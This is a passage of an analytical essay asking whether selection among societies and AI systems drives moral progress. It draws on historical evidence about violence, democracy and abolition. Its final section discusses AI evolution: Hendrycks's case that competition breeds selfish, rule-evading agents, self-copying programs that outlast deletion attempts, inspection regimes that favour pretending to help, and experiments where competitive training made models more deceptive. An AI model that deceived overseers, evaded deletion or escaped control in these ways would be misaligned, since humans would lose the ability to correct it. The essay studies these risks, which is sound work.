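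Even imagined threats can have an effect. Buchanan and Powell point out that for most of prehistory, mistaking an enemy for a friend could be fatal, while mistaking a friend for an enemy meant only a lost chance to trade. Selection should therefore have made people quick to believe that strangers are dangerous, and politicians can exploit this. Nazi Germany's manual for schoolteachers included instructions to teach the Golden Rule as applying only to "racial comrades". David Sloan Wilson, who compared moral norms to an immune system, says in Prosocial World's *Evaluating Narratives of Conscious Evolution* (2025) that groups are more inclined to believe useful falsehoods about their enemies, such as that they are monsters, when conflict is worse.

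Inclusive morality is therefore reversible. Buchanan and Powell say that the recent trend towards it is "not inevitable or perhaps even probable". They wrote partly to answer conservatives who think evolved human nature makes wide moral concern unrealistic. Sauer objects that they concede too much, because if people include outsiders only when conditions are good, the conservatives are right about the situations that matter most. Buchanan and Powell can reply that people have some control over the conditions. Vaccination, honest policing and reliable food supplies reduce the threats that make people hostile, though a government has to provide them before a crisis.

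### Whether people are discovering anything

The discussion so far has treated some changes as improvements without explaining why they are improvements. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's attitude to them. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street argues that evolution makes this hard to believe. Selection has strongly influenced our basic values, such as the belief that we should look after our children, so a realist has to explain how selection is related to moral truth.

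If selection shaped our values in ways unrelated to moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence for them to have ended up anywhere near it. A realist might say instead that recognizing moral truths helped our ancestors survive, as recognizing predators did. Street thinks a simpler explanation is that parents who felt they should feed their children left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was true. She concludes that value depends on the attitudes of those who do the valuing.

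Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. They would presumably regard the spread of this custom as moral progress. If selection shapes values as well as behaviour, survivors will tend to approve of whatever helped them survive, so their approval is poor evidence that they have become morally better.

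Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) answer that Street's argument undermines only beliefs that selection can explain. They think selection can't explain the belief that everyone's good matters equally, because people who acted on it would have lost out to people who favoured their own families. So they think people must have reached it by reason. Street had anticipated this kind of reply. She argues that when people reason about their values, they have to judge some by others, so if selection distorted them all, comparing them won't remove the distortion.

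Michael Huemer defends moral realism with evidence from history. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), he argues that values in many societies have moved in the same direction over the past few centuries, away from slavery, torture and conquest and towards democracy and equal rights for women. Genes can't have changed fast enough to cause this, and he finds the cultural explanations unconvincing. He thinks the best explanation is that people are gradually overcoming their biases and discovering moral truths, much as scientists discover physical ones.

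The trend Huemer describes may have other causes. Many countries copied liberal institutions from Britain, France or the United States, or had these imposed on them, so their agreement is not independent evidence. If thirty students copy an answer from one classmate, their agreement adds no support for that answer. Rising safety and wealth could also have moved many countries in the same direction at once, as Buchanan and Powell's theory predicts.

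Societies have also converged on terrible practices, including slavery. By Huemer's reasoning, a philosopher in 500 BC might have taken this agreement as evidence that slavery was right. Huemer could say that those societies had not examined slavery carefully, but he would then be relying more on the quality of people's reasoning than on their agreement.

Either explanation of people's current values is a problem for Smart. If selection explains those values, then by Street's argument we have little reason to think the survivors' values are better in any sense the losers would have to accept. If people reached their values by discovering moral truths, the trend could be real progress, but survival would have contributed only by giving them time to think.

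### What each explanation predicts

Reasoning, security and selection for cooperation can each explain much of the moral change of the last three centuries, because education, safety and trade increased together in many countries. Their predictions differ more when conditions are worse or outsiders have nothing to offer.

| Explanation | If threats rise | If outsiders have nothing to offer |
|---|---|---|
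| Selection for cooperation | People demand more loyalty from their own group, seek useful allies and treat other outsiders worse | People exploit or ignore them, unless good treatment costs little or improves a reputation |
| Reasoning | The arguments for including outsiders are as good as before, so most concern lasts as long as people can debate freely | People come to include them, because being useless to us is no reason for their interests to count less |
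| Security | Concern for outsiders shrinks, even if the threat is imaginary | People may include them while they feel safe, but these outsiders are among the first to lose protection |

Research on war offers a partial test. Michal Bauer and colleagues (2016) reviewed studies from several countries and found that people who had experienced more wartime violence tended to be more cooperative afterwards, sometimes years later. In studies that distinguished between recipients, the extra generosity went mainly to members of the person's own group. Both selection and security would lead us to expect this. It fits Singer's view less well, although people who have just lived through a civil war have seldom had much chance for calm debate.

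To distinguish selection from the other two explanations, researchers need to study how countries treat outsiders who are no use to anyone. They could test whether safe countries spend more on protecting such outsiders even when nobody abroad would notice if they stopped. If so, selection for cooperation is not the whole explanation.

Reasoning is harder to distinguish from security, because Buchanan and Powell's theory includes both. The best test cases would be countries that faced a serious threat but kept a free press and open courts. If their people kept protecting outsiders who couldn't help them, that would favour Singer's emphasis on reasoning, but it would favour security if they stopped while the arguments for protecting outsiders were still widely published.

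Smart's claim is about collectives that last a very long time, which are likely to go through many wars, famines and epidemics. If the security explanation is right, each could undo some of the moral gains of the quieter years before it. The long-run trend would then depend on whether people recover those gains before the next disaster, and surviving a disaster doesn't ensure that they will.

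## What the historical record shows about moral progress

The case for moral progress usually begins with violence, because historians have better records of killing than of kindness. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker argued that people have become far less violent over thousands of years. He calculated that violence caused about 15% of deaths at a set of prehistoric sites and about 3% in the twentieth century, even including genocides and man-made famines. He added that European governments stopped burning heretics, torturing suspects and hanging people for petty theft.

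The prehistoric figure is the weakest part of this evidence. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected that archaeologists had chosen several of the sites because they showed signs of violence, which makes them a poor sample of prehistoric life.

### Murder and war

The evidence on murder is much stronger. The criminologist Manuel Eisner (2003) collected estimates that historians had made from coroners' and court records across western Europe. In England, the homicide rate fell from about 23 per 100,000 people a year in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries to about 7 in the sixteenth and about 1 in the twentieth. Other countries followed at different times, with Italy among the last. Better medicine explains some of the recent decline, because surgeons now save people who would once have died of their wounds, but most of the fall came before doctors could treat such wounds effectively.

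These figures count only killings at home. In the eighteenth century, when England had roughly 100 homicides a year, about 3,000 Africans a year died on British slave ships. Including those deaths would raise the rate to around 50 per 100,000, about twice the medieval one. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the medieval figure also leaves out killings abroad, but it shows that a society can become peaceful at home while treating outsiders terribly.

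War is harder to judge. The great powers have not fought one another directly since the Korean War, and Pinker treats this "long peace" as part of the decline in violence. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2016) replied that it is too short to show that the risk of war has fallen, because a few enormous wars cause most of the deaths. In their 2,000 years of data, conflicts that killed at least 10 million people were more than a century apart on average. If such wars happen at random, once a century on average, the chance of going 80 years without one is about 45%. Pinker answered that he had described a decline without promising it would last.

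The political scientist Bear Braumoeller also doubted that people had become less warlike. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he measured how often countries used force against each other relative to their opportunities to do so. The rate rose until the end of the Cold War and then fell. Once a war started, it was about as likely to become extremely deadly as a war in the nineteenth century. Aaron Clauset (2018) calculated that the long peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before we could distinguish it from luck.

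Recent figures on war are discouraging. Uppsala University's Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026) counts 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023. Organized violence killed about 244,600 people, more than in all but one other year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counts six conflicts between states and estimates that total deaths fell slightly, from 249,000 to 238,000. Both estimates for 2025 amount to about 3 deaths per 100,000 people worldwide, compared with around 400 per 100,000 a year during the Second World War. The world is therefore more violent than it was a few years ago but far less violent than in the early 1940s, and neither comparison establishes a long-run trend.

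### Who is counted

Democracy is another possible measure, since it gives people some protection from their own rulers. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) scores countries from 0 to 1 on how fair their elections are and how well courts, legislatures and civil liberties limit the government. The world average has fallen, though the size of the fall depends on how countries are weighted.

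| Weight given to each country | Peak | Fall since the peak | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | Back to 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | Back to 1978 |
| By size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | More than 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

The last row is the worst of the three, and it matters most for the leading-edge reading of Smart's claim because large economies are closer to his "leading networks" than small, poor countries are.

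Nord and colleagues also find that 74% of people lived in autocracies in 2025, up from 50% in 2005. India, which they now class as an autocracy, accounts for about 18 of those 24 percentage points, so the increase would be much smaller if India were still counted as a democracy. Over two centuries, democracy has clearly spread on any of these weightings, since hardly anyone in 1800 could vote in a fair election.

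A person born today is much less likely to be in bondage than a person was in 1860, although the number of people in bondage has not obviously fallen. The International Labour Organization and two partners estimated in 2022 that 27.6 million people were doing forced labour. There were about as many American slaves and privately owned Russian serfs combined in 1860. But the world then had about 1.3 billion people, so those two groups alone were about 2% of humanity, while today's victims are about 0.35%.

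Animal slaughter has increased both in total and per person. Humans now slaughter about ten land animals per person each year, mostly chickens, compared with fewer than three in 1961. Anyone who gives a chicken's suffering more than a tiny weight could reasonably conclude that the last sixty years were a period of moral decline.

The case for moral progress is therefore strongest in how societies have treated their own people over several centuries. It is weaker for war, and it fails for farmed animals.

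### What selection would have to do

Even a real moral improvement need not come from selection. Suppose ten kingdoms use torture, and all ten abolish it in the same year after their judges read the same book. Average conduct has improved, but no kingdom has failed, grown faster or served as a model for the others, so the between-group term in the Price equation is zero.

Selection among societies can explain moral progress only if more moral societies outlasted, outgrew or were copied more than others because of their morals. To show this, historians would need to find that the moral difference came before the success, and to compare societies with similar wealth and weapons, since those could also explain the success.

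A moral custom can also spread because it is associated with something else that succeeds. Biologists say a gene "hitchhikes" when it becomes common because it sits next to a useful gene on the same chromosome. Similarly, people in many countries play football partly because Britain had a large empire and extensive trade, not because football made Britain powerful.

### Britain and the slave trade

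Britain's abolition of the slave trade is one of the best examples in history of concern for outsiders. Before Parliament banned the trade in 1807, British ships carried about half of the Africans taken across the Atlantic, and British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates that Britain's campaign against the trade cost the country about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years. About 5,000 British people also died in the campaign, mainly of disease.

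Only a small part of that 1.8% was government spending. The navy, courts and diplomacy cost 0.05% of national income, and compensation to slave owners another 0.09%. Most of the rest was business that Britain gave up, such as selling slaves (0.55%) and exporting goods to the West Indies (0.54%). The total is uncertain because it depends on guesses about how those trades would have grown, but Britain clearly lost money.

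The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the sugar colonies were already declining and that abolition suited Britain's new industrial economy. Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that British slavery was near the height of its potential and that public campaigning had forced the government to act against the country's economic interests. Kaufmann and Pape call Williams's decline thesis discredited. David Beck Ryden has defended a narrower version, in which overproduction of sugar caused a short crisis between 1799 and 1807, but according to an exchange in *The New York Review of Books*, Drescher found errors in it. A brief crisis might help explain why Parliament acted in 1807, but it can't explain why Britain kept paying for sixty years.

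Other motives weren't purely humanitarian either. Robin Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, points out that Britain had become an ally of Haiti, where enslaved people had freed themselves by force, and that British politicians did not want the United States to get the moral credit for acting first. Kaufmann and Pape think the core campaigners, Protestants outside the established Church, cared less about universal human equality than about saving England from divine punishment. There were never enough of these campaigners to control Parliament, but the main parties were often closely matched, so at several points one party needed their support and gave them abolition in return.

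Britain's sugar colonies lost ground to their rivals after Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807. Over the next 35 years, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25%, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Britain grew richer overall, but it had been industrializing before abolition.

British politicians had expected other countries to quickly copy Britain's ban on the slave trade, but slave ships carried an average of 525,000 Africans a decade across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarizes research by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan on Britain's naval patrols against the trade. At their peak, the patrols used more than 14% of the British fleet. They captured about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people, but reduced the trade only modestly. Brazil's 1850 law against the trade had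 a much larger effect, and Brazil passed it partly because the British navy had begun seizing its ships. Gwee and Tan also examined votes in Parliament on whether to end the patrols, and found that moral conviction explained support for them better than anything else.

Abolition therefore spread largely because Britain was powerful enough to impose it. There is little sign that abolition made Britain powerful. Britain could have used the same navy to protect the slave trade if its convictions had been different.

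The American Civil War is better evidence for selection. The northern states had abolished slavery and had about 22 million people, compared with 9 million in the Confederacy, some 3.5 million of them enslaved. Immigrants mostly avoided the South, and about 180,000 Black soldiers, many of whom had escaped from slavery, fought for the Union. Slavery probably weakened the Confederacy. But Rome conquered most of its neighbours while keeping millions of slaves, so slavery has not consistently made societies lose.

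### Human sacrifice

Societies on every inhabited continent except perhaps Australia once killed people to please gods or honour dead rulers. Almost none do now, which could mean that societies with the practice failed. In *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies* (2016), Joseph Watts and colleagues tested how the practice affected societies that had it by studying 93 traditional Austronesian cultures, whose ancestors had spread from Taiwan across the Pacific and as far as Madagascar.

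The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *The Dark Side of Religion* reports that 40 of the 93 cultures practised human sacrifice. The proportion was 25% among egalitarian cultures and 67% among the most unequal. These figures don't show whether sacrifice or inequality came first, so the researchers used a family tree of the languages to estimate what each culture's ancestors had been like. A model in which sacrifice could change the rate at which cultures gained or lost inherited ranks fitted better than one in which it couldn't. Cultures with sacrifice were less likely to lose their hierarchies and more likely to develop rigid classes.

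Critics of this method object that cultures borrow from their neighbours, so their history doesn't form a neat tree. Gray and Watts (2017), in *Cultural macroevolution matters*, reply that language trees remained accurate in simulations with realistic levels of borrowing. This supports the language trees, but a ritual might pass between islands more easily than words for "hand" or "eye".

If the result is right, cruelty can help a social order last. The elites organized the killings, and the victims usually came from the lower classes. But helping a hierarchy last is different from helping the whole society last, and Gray and Watts say that sacrifice need not have benefited the group as a whole.

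Peter Turchin thinks larger societies are different. Zenpundit's *Turchin on Human Sacrifice and Society* quotes his objections that Watts and colleagues didn't test a rival theory and that their sample left out all truly large societies. Researchers on his Seshat project have suggested that sacrifice becomes destabilizing in societies of more than about 100,000 people. In a popular version of this idea, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *The Puzzle of Human Sacrifice*, states ruled by god-kings who relied on sacrifice and slavery were too unstable to resist invasion.

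If human sacrifice made societies more likely to fall, that would be selection against a terrible practice, and Smart could reasonably cite it. The Aztec empire is an uncertain example. Resentful neighbours helped Spain destroy it in 1521, but they practised sacrifice too, smallpox had killed many of the defenders, and the empire had already grown to several million people. In Hawaii, sacrifice ended when the royal family abolished the old religion in 1819, not because the kingdom fell to a gentler rival.

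### Gods who punish wrongdoing

Research on moralizing gods concerns belief more than behaviour, but it includes the most ambitious attempt to test whether selection favours morality. In *Big Gods* (2013), the psychologist Ara Norenzayan argued that people cheat strangers less if they think a god is watching. In his account, societies that believed in such gods could therefore cooperate on a larger scale, outcompete others and spread their religion.

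If moralizing gods helped large societies form, belief in them should appear before those societies do. Gray and Watts report a test of this in 96 Austronesian cultures. Only six had a moralizing high god, and these beliefs tended to appear after complex political systems, often in cultures that had early contact with Muslim traders. A broader belief that ancestors or spirits punish wrongdoing was much more common, and it seemed to help political complexity arise but not to sustain it.

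In 2019, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues on the Seshat project published a much larger test in *Nature*. Using the databank's records of social complexity, they concluded that moralizing gods usually appeared only after societies had passed about a million people. If they were right, such gods might have helped hold large societies together but could not have created them.

Bret Beheim and colleagues found that in 61% of the records, nobody knew whether people believed in moralizing gods, and the Seshat team had treated these unknowns as evidence that they did not. Suppose people in a valley worshipped a punishing god for 1,000 years but had writing only for the last 300. The team's method would date their belief to the start of writing, which tends to appear in large societies. When Beheim and colleagues left out the unknown cases or estimated them by standard methods, the result reversed,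 and moralizing gods appeared before large societies.

The Seshat team retracted the paper in 2021. The reversal didn't prove Norenzayan right, because leaving out the unknowns removes most of the small societies his theory is about. In 2022, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues published a new analysis with fuller data on beliefs. They again found that moralizing religion had not driven the growth of social complexity. War between groups, along with the resources to support it, seemed to have encouraged both the religion and the complexity.

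Even if Norenzayan is right, belief in moralizing gods may encourage cooperation only within a group. The crusaders who took Jerusalem in 1099 believed in a moralizing god and killed most of the people they found there.

### Faster causes of moral change

Of the changes in the historical record, the fall in the murder rate may be the one that selection explains best. A king whose subjects spend less time on feuds has more taxpayers and soldiers, so states that suppressed private violence could have beaten states that didn't. But this advantage gives a ruler no reason to stop his own cruelty or to protect anyone he doesn't rule.

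More recent moral changes have happened too fast to be explained by some societies replacing others. The Netherlands introduced same-sex marriage in 2001, and more than thirty countries have followed, none of them by replacing a country that refused. Since 1945 hardly any state has disappeared through conquest. The European colonial empires did break up, which somewhat supports the idea that oppressive collectives fail, but they failed largely because their subjects organized against them.

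None of the other explanations is sufficient alone. Most Britons already thought slavery was wrong by the middle of the eighteenth century, yet almost nobody campaigned against the trade before the 1780s. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown describes this gap between holding a value and feeling compelled to act on it. Singer's theory that reasoning widens moral concern therefore doesn't fully explain how agreement turned into action. Wealth helped Britain pay for abolition, but the Dutch were also rich and kept slavery in their Caribbean colonies until 1863. Revolts also mattered, because after tens of thousands of enslaved people rose up in Jamaica in 1831, Parliament found it harder to believe that slavery could continue peacefully.

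The most convincing account of abolition combines these causes. The aim came from moral argument, campaigners and rebels made inaction politically damaging, and a rich country with a strong navy forced the policy on others. Imitation mattered more later, once opposition to slavery had become respectable. Selection may explain why states strong enough to do this existed, but it is much less able to explain why one of them used its strength against the slave trade.

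### How large a setback would count

Smart accepts that moral progress has been uneven. In his replies to Alex, he says the "arc has more humps than Pinker portrayed", and he praises Rutger Bregman for showing that life was much less violent before the age of empires. This concession weakens his case more than he seems to realize. If early foragers were fairly peaceful, societies would have become more violent and less moral for thousands of years as they grew larger and more complex, before violence eventually decreased.

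Alex also asked whether extreme inequality might be a subtler form of violence that Pinker's figures miss. Smart mostly answered by recommending other books that found the same trend. Poverty and murder are different things, but a claim about ethics and empathy needs a measure of how the strong treat the weak, and homicide rates are only part of that measure.

Smart sets no limit in this exchange on how deep or long a setback could be. He expects complexity and morality to rise and fall together, so a collapse that destroyed both wouldn't refute him. Societies that became steadily more complex while treating people worse would undermine his claim.

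To test the leading-edge reading, Smart could take today's ten largest economies and record what share of the people under their control, at home or abroad, they enslave, torture or imprison without a fair trial. If the ten largest economies in 2125 are more complex but the share is higher, and has been for most of the century, the reading is false. A century is longer than most dictatorships last, including the Soviet Union, which lasted 69 years. Smart might ask for longer, given how he interprets the fall of Rome. But if he allows a thousand years, the claim is no useful guide to the next few centuries.

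Democracy weighted by the size of economies has declined for 25 years while technology has become more complex. Twenty-five years is too short to refute him, just as eighty years without a world war is too short to prove Pinker right. The test could also include farmed animals. The number killed per person has been rising for more than sixty years, most of all in countries that were quickly becoming richer.

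## What is selected in machine and mixed collectives

Smart expects machines to become more ethical than any living creature, partly because people are domesticating them by retiring the ones that do not live well with us. This is a claim about selection, so we can examine it as we did clans and kingdoms, by asking what varies, what passes from one generation to the next, and who or what determines which variants spread.

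### Variation, copying and selection among AI systems

A language model consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Computers can copy these weights almost perfectly, so AI systems easily meet the condition of heredity, which is the one states meet worst. New variants appear when people retrain a model, train a new model on an older model's answers, or change the instructions and tools that turn a model into an agent. Selection can then happen at several stages.

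| Stage | Who or what selects | What tends to spread |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A score chosen by the developer | Behaviour that scores well, including faults that the scoring misses |
| Release | The developer | Models that pass its tests and look profitable |
| Sale | Buyers and users | Models that are useful, cheap or pleasant to use |
| Public copying of weights and agent designs | Anyone with a suitable computer | Whatever each copier wants |
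| Programs that copy themselves | Available computers and attempts at deletion | Programs that copy themselves quickly and are hard to delete |

Training is closer to learning than to natural selection, since it usually adjusts one model instead of choosing among many. But it shares selection's weakness of rewarding the score rather than what the developer hoped the score would measure. If raters prefer flattering answers, the model will learn to flatter them.

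In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out that AI developers borrow from one another and make large deliberate changes. AI lineages therefore mix, and natural selection explains less about how AI systems change than about how animals evolve.

Selection differs most between systems that people breed and systems that only have to survive. Developers, buyers and hobbyists copy the systems that give them what they want. Programs that copy themselves can spread even if nobody wants anything from them. In Tierra, a simulation the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites soon evolved that were too short to copy themselves and used their neighbours' copying instructions instead.

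The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests whether the new version codes better. Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests and none of the agents reproduces in the wild.

### Competition and domestication

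Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will produce selfish AI systems even if nobody wants them. By "selfish" he means that they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans, whether or not they feel anything. He thinks that rivalry between companies and between armies will weaken safety measures, so natural selection will determine which systems spread. He also thinks that natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour.

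For example, one company might tell its AI agent not to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The rival's agent can do everything the first one can, plus some profitable things that are illegal. If it does better, other companies will copy it. They will also stop checking its work after a few months without mistakes, because checking is expensive. Hendrycks adds that AI systems may eventually design their own successors, and could go through millions of generations in a human lifetime. One careful developer couldn't prevent this, because less careful ones would win the customers.

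Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, and people have bred most of them to be gentle by killing the ones that bite or not letting them breed. They think the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. If people do, the population is domesticated and evolves whatever traits its breeders want. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that a population that has escaped human control, or "gone feral", could become dangerous. When they wrote, GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

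They also deny that fierce competition between companies makes products ruthless. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) cites aviation, which became much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed failures in the airline's security, and the resulting settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

Aviation is a favourable example, because everyone hears about a crash and the victims are mostly customers. Competition also produced cigarettes, which killed customers slowly enough that they kept buying them. And the person who chooses a product may not be the one it harms. A landlord might buy a program that sets rents because it gets more money out of tenants. The program would be perfectly domesticated, since it does what its owner wants, but it would serve the landlord at the tenants' expense. Boudry and Friederich themselves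 warn that domesticated doesn't mean safe, because an army could breed systems for killing.

Hendrycks's prediction is therefore most plausible where breaking rules is profitable, the people who choose a system can't see the harm or don't suffer it, and rivals quickly copy the winner. Boudry and Friederich's prediction is most plausible where the people who control copying can recognize bad behaviour and have a reason to care.

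Breeders could find it difficult to recognize the trait they want, since an intelligent system might work out what they are looking for and fake it. Boudry and Friederich answer that this assumes the selfishness that natural selection was supposed to explain, which is a fair objection to Hendrycks's account of where selfishness comes from. But a tendency to deceive could also begin as an accident of training, and breeders who can't detect it would then copy it along with the system's other traits.

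The scientists Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry have revived the argument in a paper on "evolvable AI" (2026). According to the abstract in The Living Library, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think AI is moving towards ecosystem scenarios, because anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and some of these people will favour systems that get attention or evade filters. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval farmers developed crops without any central plan, and breeders with different tastes produce a variety of dogs, not one aggressive type. This is a good argument against expecting all AI systems to become selfish, but it is less reassuring if a few dangerous ones could do a lot of damage.

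Müller and his co-authors also object that breeding cows for milk doesn't make them harder to control, whereas people are breeding AI for intelligence, the trait that lets humans control other animals. Boudry answers that chess computers now play far better than any grandmaster and are as easy to control as ever. But a chess program can only move pieces, while an agent with a company's passwords and bank account could do much more if it had a reason to.

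Both sides agree that feral AI would be hard to eliminate, because attempts to delete it would select for copies that evade deletion, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose 10,000 copies of a program are loose on the internet, and 100 of them can hide from a scan that deletes 99% of the others. After one scan, the 100 hidden copies and 99 others remain, so the share that can hide has risen from 1% to about 50%. After a second scan it is about 99%. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has never ended in catastrophe. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty does not justify delaying affordable measures against serious or irreversible damage.

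The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says in a press release that central human control over AI reproduction has to be "absolute and complete", which is hard to imagine when people have already downloaded so many models. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, make the more practical point that regulators need a way to measure when a system is evolvable enough to need controls.

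### Whether dependence on humans would make AI helpful

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests this idea with a mathematical model of human and AI populations.

The AI population consists of lineages, such as families of models with the same weights. Each lineage contains many instances, which are equal units of computing power. In every cycle of training and deployment, an instance either serves humans, which uses up a fraction *c* of the resources it could have used to multiply, or uses all its resources to multiply. A lineage passes on the share *f* of its instances that help. Lo and Zhao call helping "aligned" behaviour and the alternative "self-directed".

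Each cycle also has a probability *p* of a shock, such as a hardware failure or a fault in the shared weights, that hits every instance of a lineage at once and leaves them all needing repair. Humans repair a helpful instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they direct their repairs. The lineage may also be able to repair itself, and *h* is its repair capacity divided by the humans'.

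It isn't enough that helping makes humans more numerous or better at repairs. If every lineage benefits equally, the ones that don't help get the same benefit for nothing and multiply faster. Selection can favour helping only if humans treat helpful instances better than others. If they do this only through repairs, the share of helpful instances that maximizes a lineage's long-run growth is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1)

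where a negative result means 0 and a result above 1 means 1. The first term is the value of helping as insurance against shocks. The rest is what a lineage loses from that incentive because humans mistakenly repair self-directed instances, or because it can repair itself.

Suppose a shock hits in 2% of cycles, helping uses 10% of an instance's resources, humans never make mistakes and the lineage can't repair itself. A lineage that never helps grows fastest in ordinary cycles but dies out in the first shock, while one whose instances all help survives the shock but grows 10% less in every ordinary cycle. The formula gives *f* = 0.02/0.10, or 20%. Over 50 cycles with one shock, a lineage in which 20% of instances help ends up about 13 times as large as one in which all do.

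The share falls quickly if humans make mistakes or the lineage gains some independence.

| Accuracy of human repairs (*s*) | No self-repair | Self-repair at 10% of human capacity | Self-repair at 20% of human capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | under 1% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these values of *p* and *c*, selection favours no help if humans' targeting is less than about 85.5% accurate, even when the lineage depends on them completely. It also favours no help once the lineage's own repair capacity reaches about 20% of the humans' capacity, even if their targeting is perfectly accurate.

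Rewards in ordinary times work much better. If humans are 95% accurate and their reward is worth at least 11% of an instance's normal growth, the reward makes up for what the instance loses by helping, and selection favours lineages whose instances all help. This is the most hopeful result in the paper because buyers do pay for helpful AI, though they can pay only for help they recognize.

Lo and Zhao then show how the incentives could disappear. A lineage will stop helping and invest in repairing itself if that gives it more protection for the same resources. A growing AI population can also spread human repairs too thinly to matter. Checking which systems are helpful takes effort, so people may leave it to others, just as villagers who obey a rule may leave punishing violators to someone else.

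Even if some helpful AI instances survive, there may be too few of them. Suppose that helpful instances benefit humans as much as self-directed ones harm them, and that AI has become so abundant that humans' natural growth hardly matters. About half of the instances then have to help for the human population to keep growing, a much larger share than any in the table. If fewer help and AI can outgrow humans without their repairs, the human population eventually dies out. If AI can't repair itself, the harm is limited because AI also declines when there are fewer humans to repair it. Between these two cases, the outcome can depend on chance. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from one starting point, varying only when shocks happened, and humans won within ten generations in 52% of them.

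Strict control doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because harsh penalties can favor systems that pretend to help if inspectors make mistakes. In another of their examples, helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, pretending to help by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. Inspectors wrongly fail 10% of the systems that really help. If a failed inspection removes 30% of a system's growth, real helpers do best. If it removes 90%, pretenders do best, because helpers on average keep only 82% of their potential growth, compared with 85% for pretenders.

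The numbers are only illustrations, as Lo and Zhao say, since nobody knows the real values. The results also depend on how long a cycle lasts, and the model treats each AI system as either helping or harming humans, when a system may help its owner by harming someone else. But the model does clarify that Smart's domestication argument, in which retiring bad machines makes the rest better, works only if people can tell which machines are bad and keep the power to retire them.

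### Experiments with populations of agents

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), an early experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, tested how AI agents behave when the successful ones are copied. Groups of 12 agents decided how much to give one another, with every gift worth twice as much to the recipient as to the giver. The half with the most points survived into the next generation, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before choosing their own. Over ten generations, agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous, while those using GPT-4o did not. The same rules therefore led to different levels of generosity depending on how companies had trained the models, though all the models tested are now old.

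Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Strategies that scored well got more copies. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, especially when a match was likely to end soon. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even then, and did very badly against hostile opponents. As with human merchants, cooperation was safest when the players expected to meet again.

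In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado found that cleverer models cooperated less. Each agent started with 100 points and could keep them or put them in a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. In a group of four, an agent that contributes gets back only 50 of its own points, but everyone ends up with 200 if they all contribute. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while o1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, contributed 20%. This counts against Smart's view that AI will be more ethical because it can learn so much more.

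Groups with more reasoning agents earned less. But within a group, an agent that keeps its points always finishes ahead of those that contribute. Selection within groups would therefore favour the reasoning agents, while selection between groups would favour the generous ones. The result shows that better reasoning doesn't automatically make an agent more generous, though newer models may behave differently, and reasoning about points in a game is not the same as moral reasoning.

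The most relevant experiment for commercial AI is *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) by Batu El and James Zou. They had language models compete to sell products, win votes and get attention on social media, then trained the models on the messages preferred by simulated audiences. This training made the models more successful but also less honest.

| Competition for | Gain from training | Change in behaviour |
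|---|---|---|
| Customers | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Votes | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Attention | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

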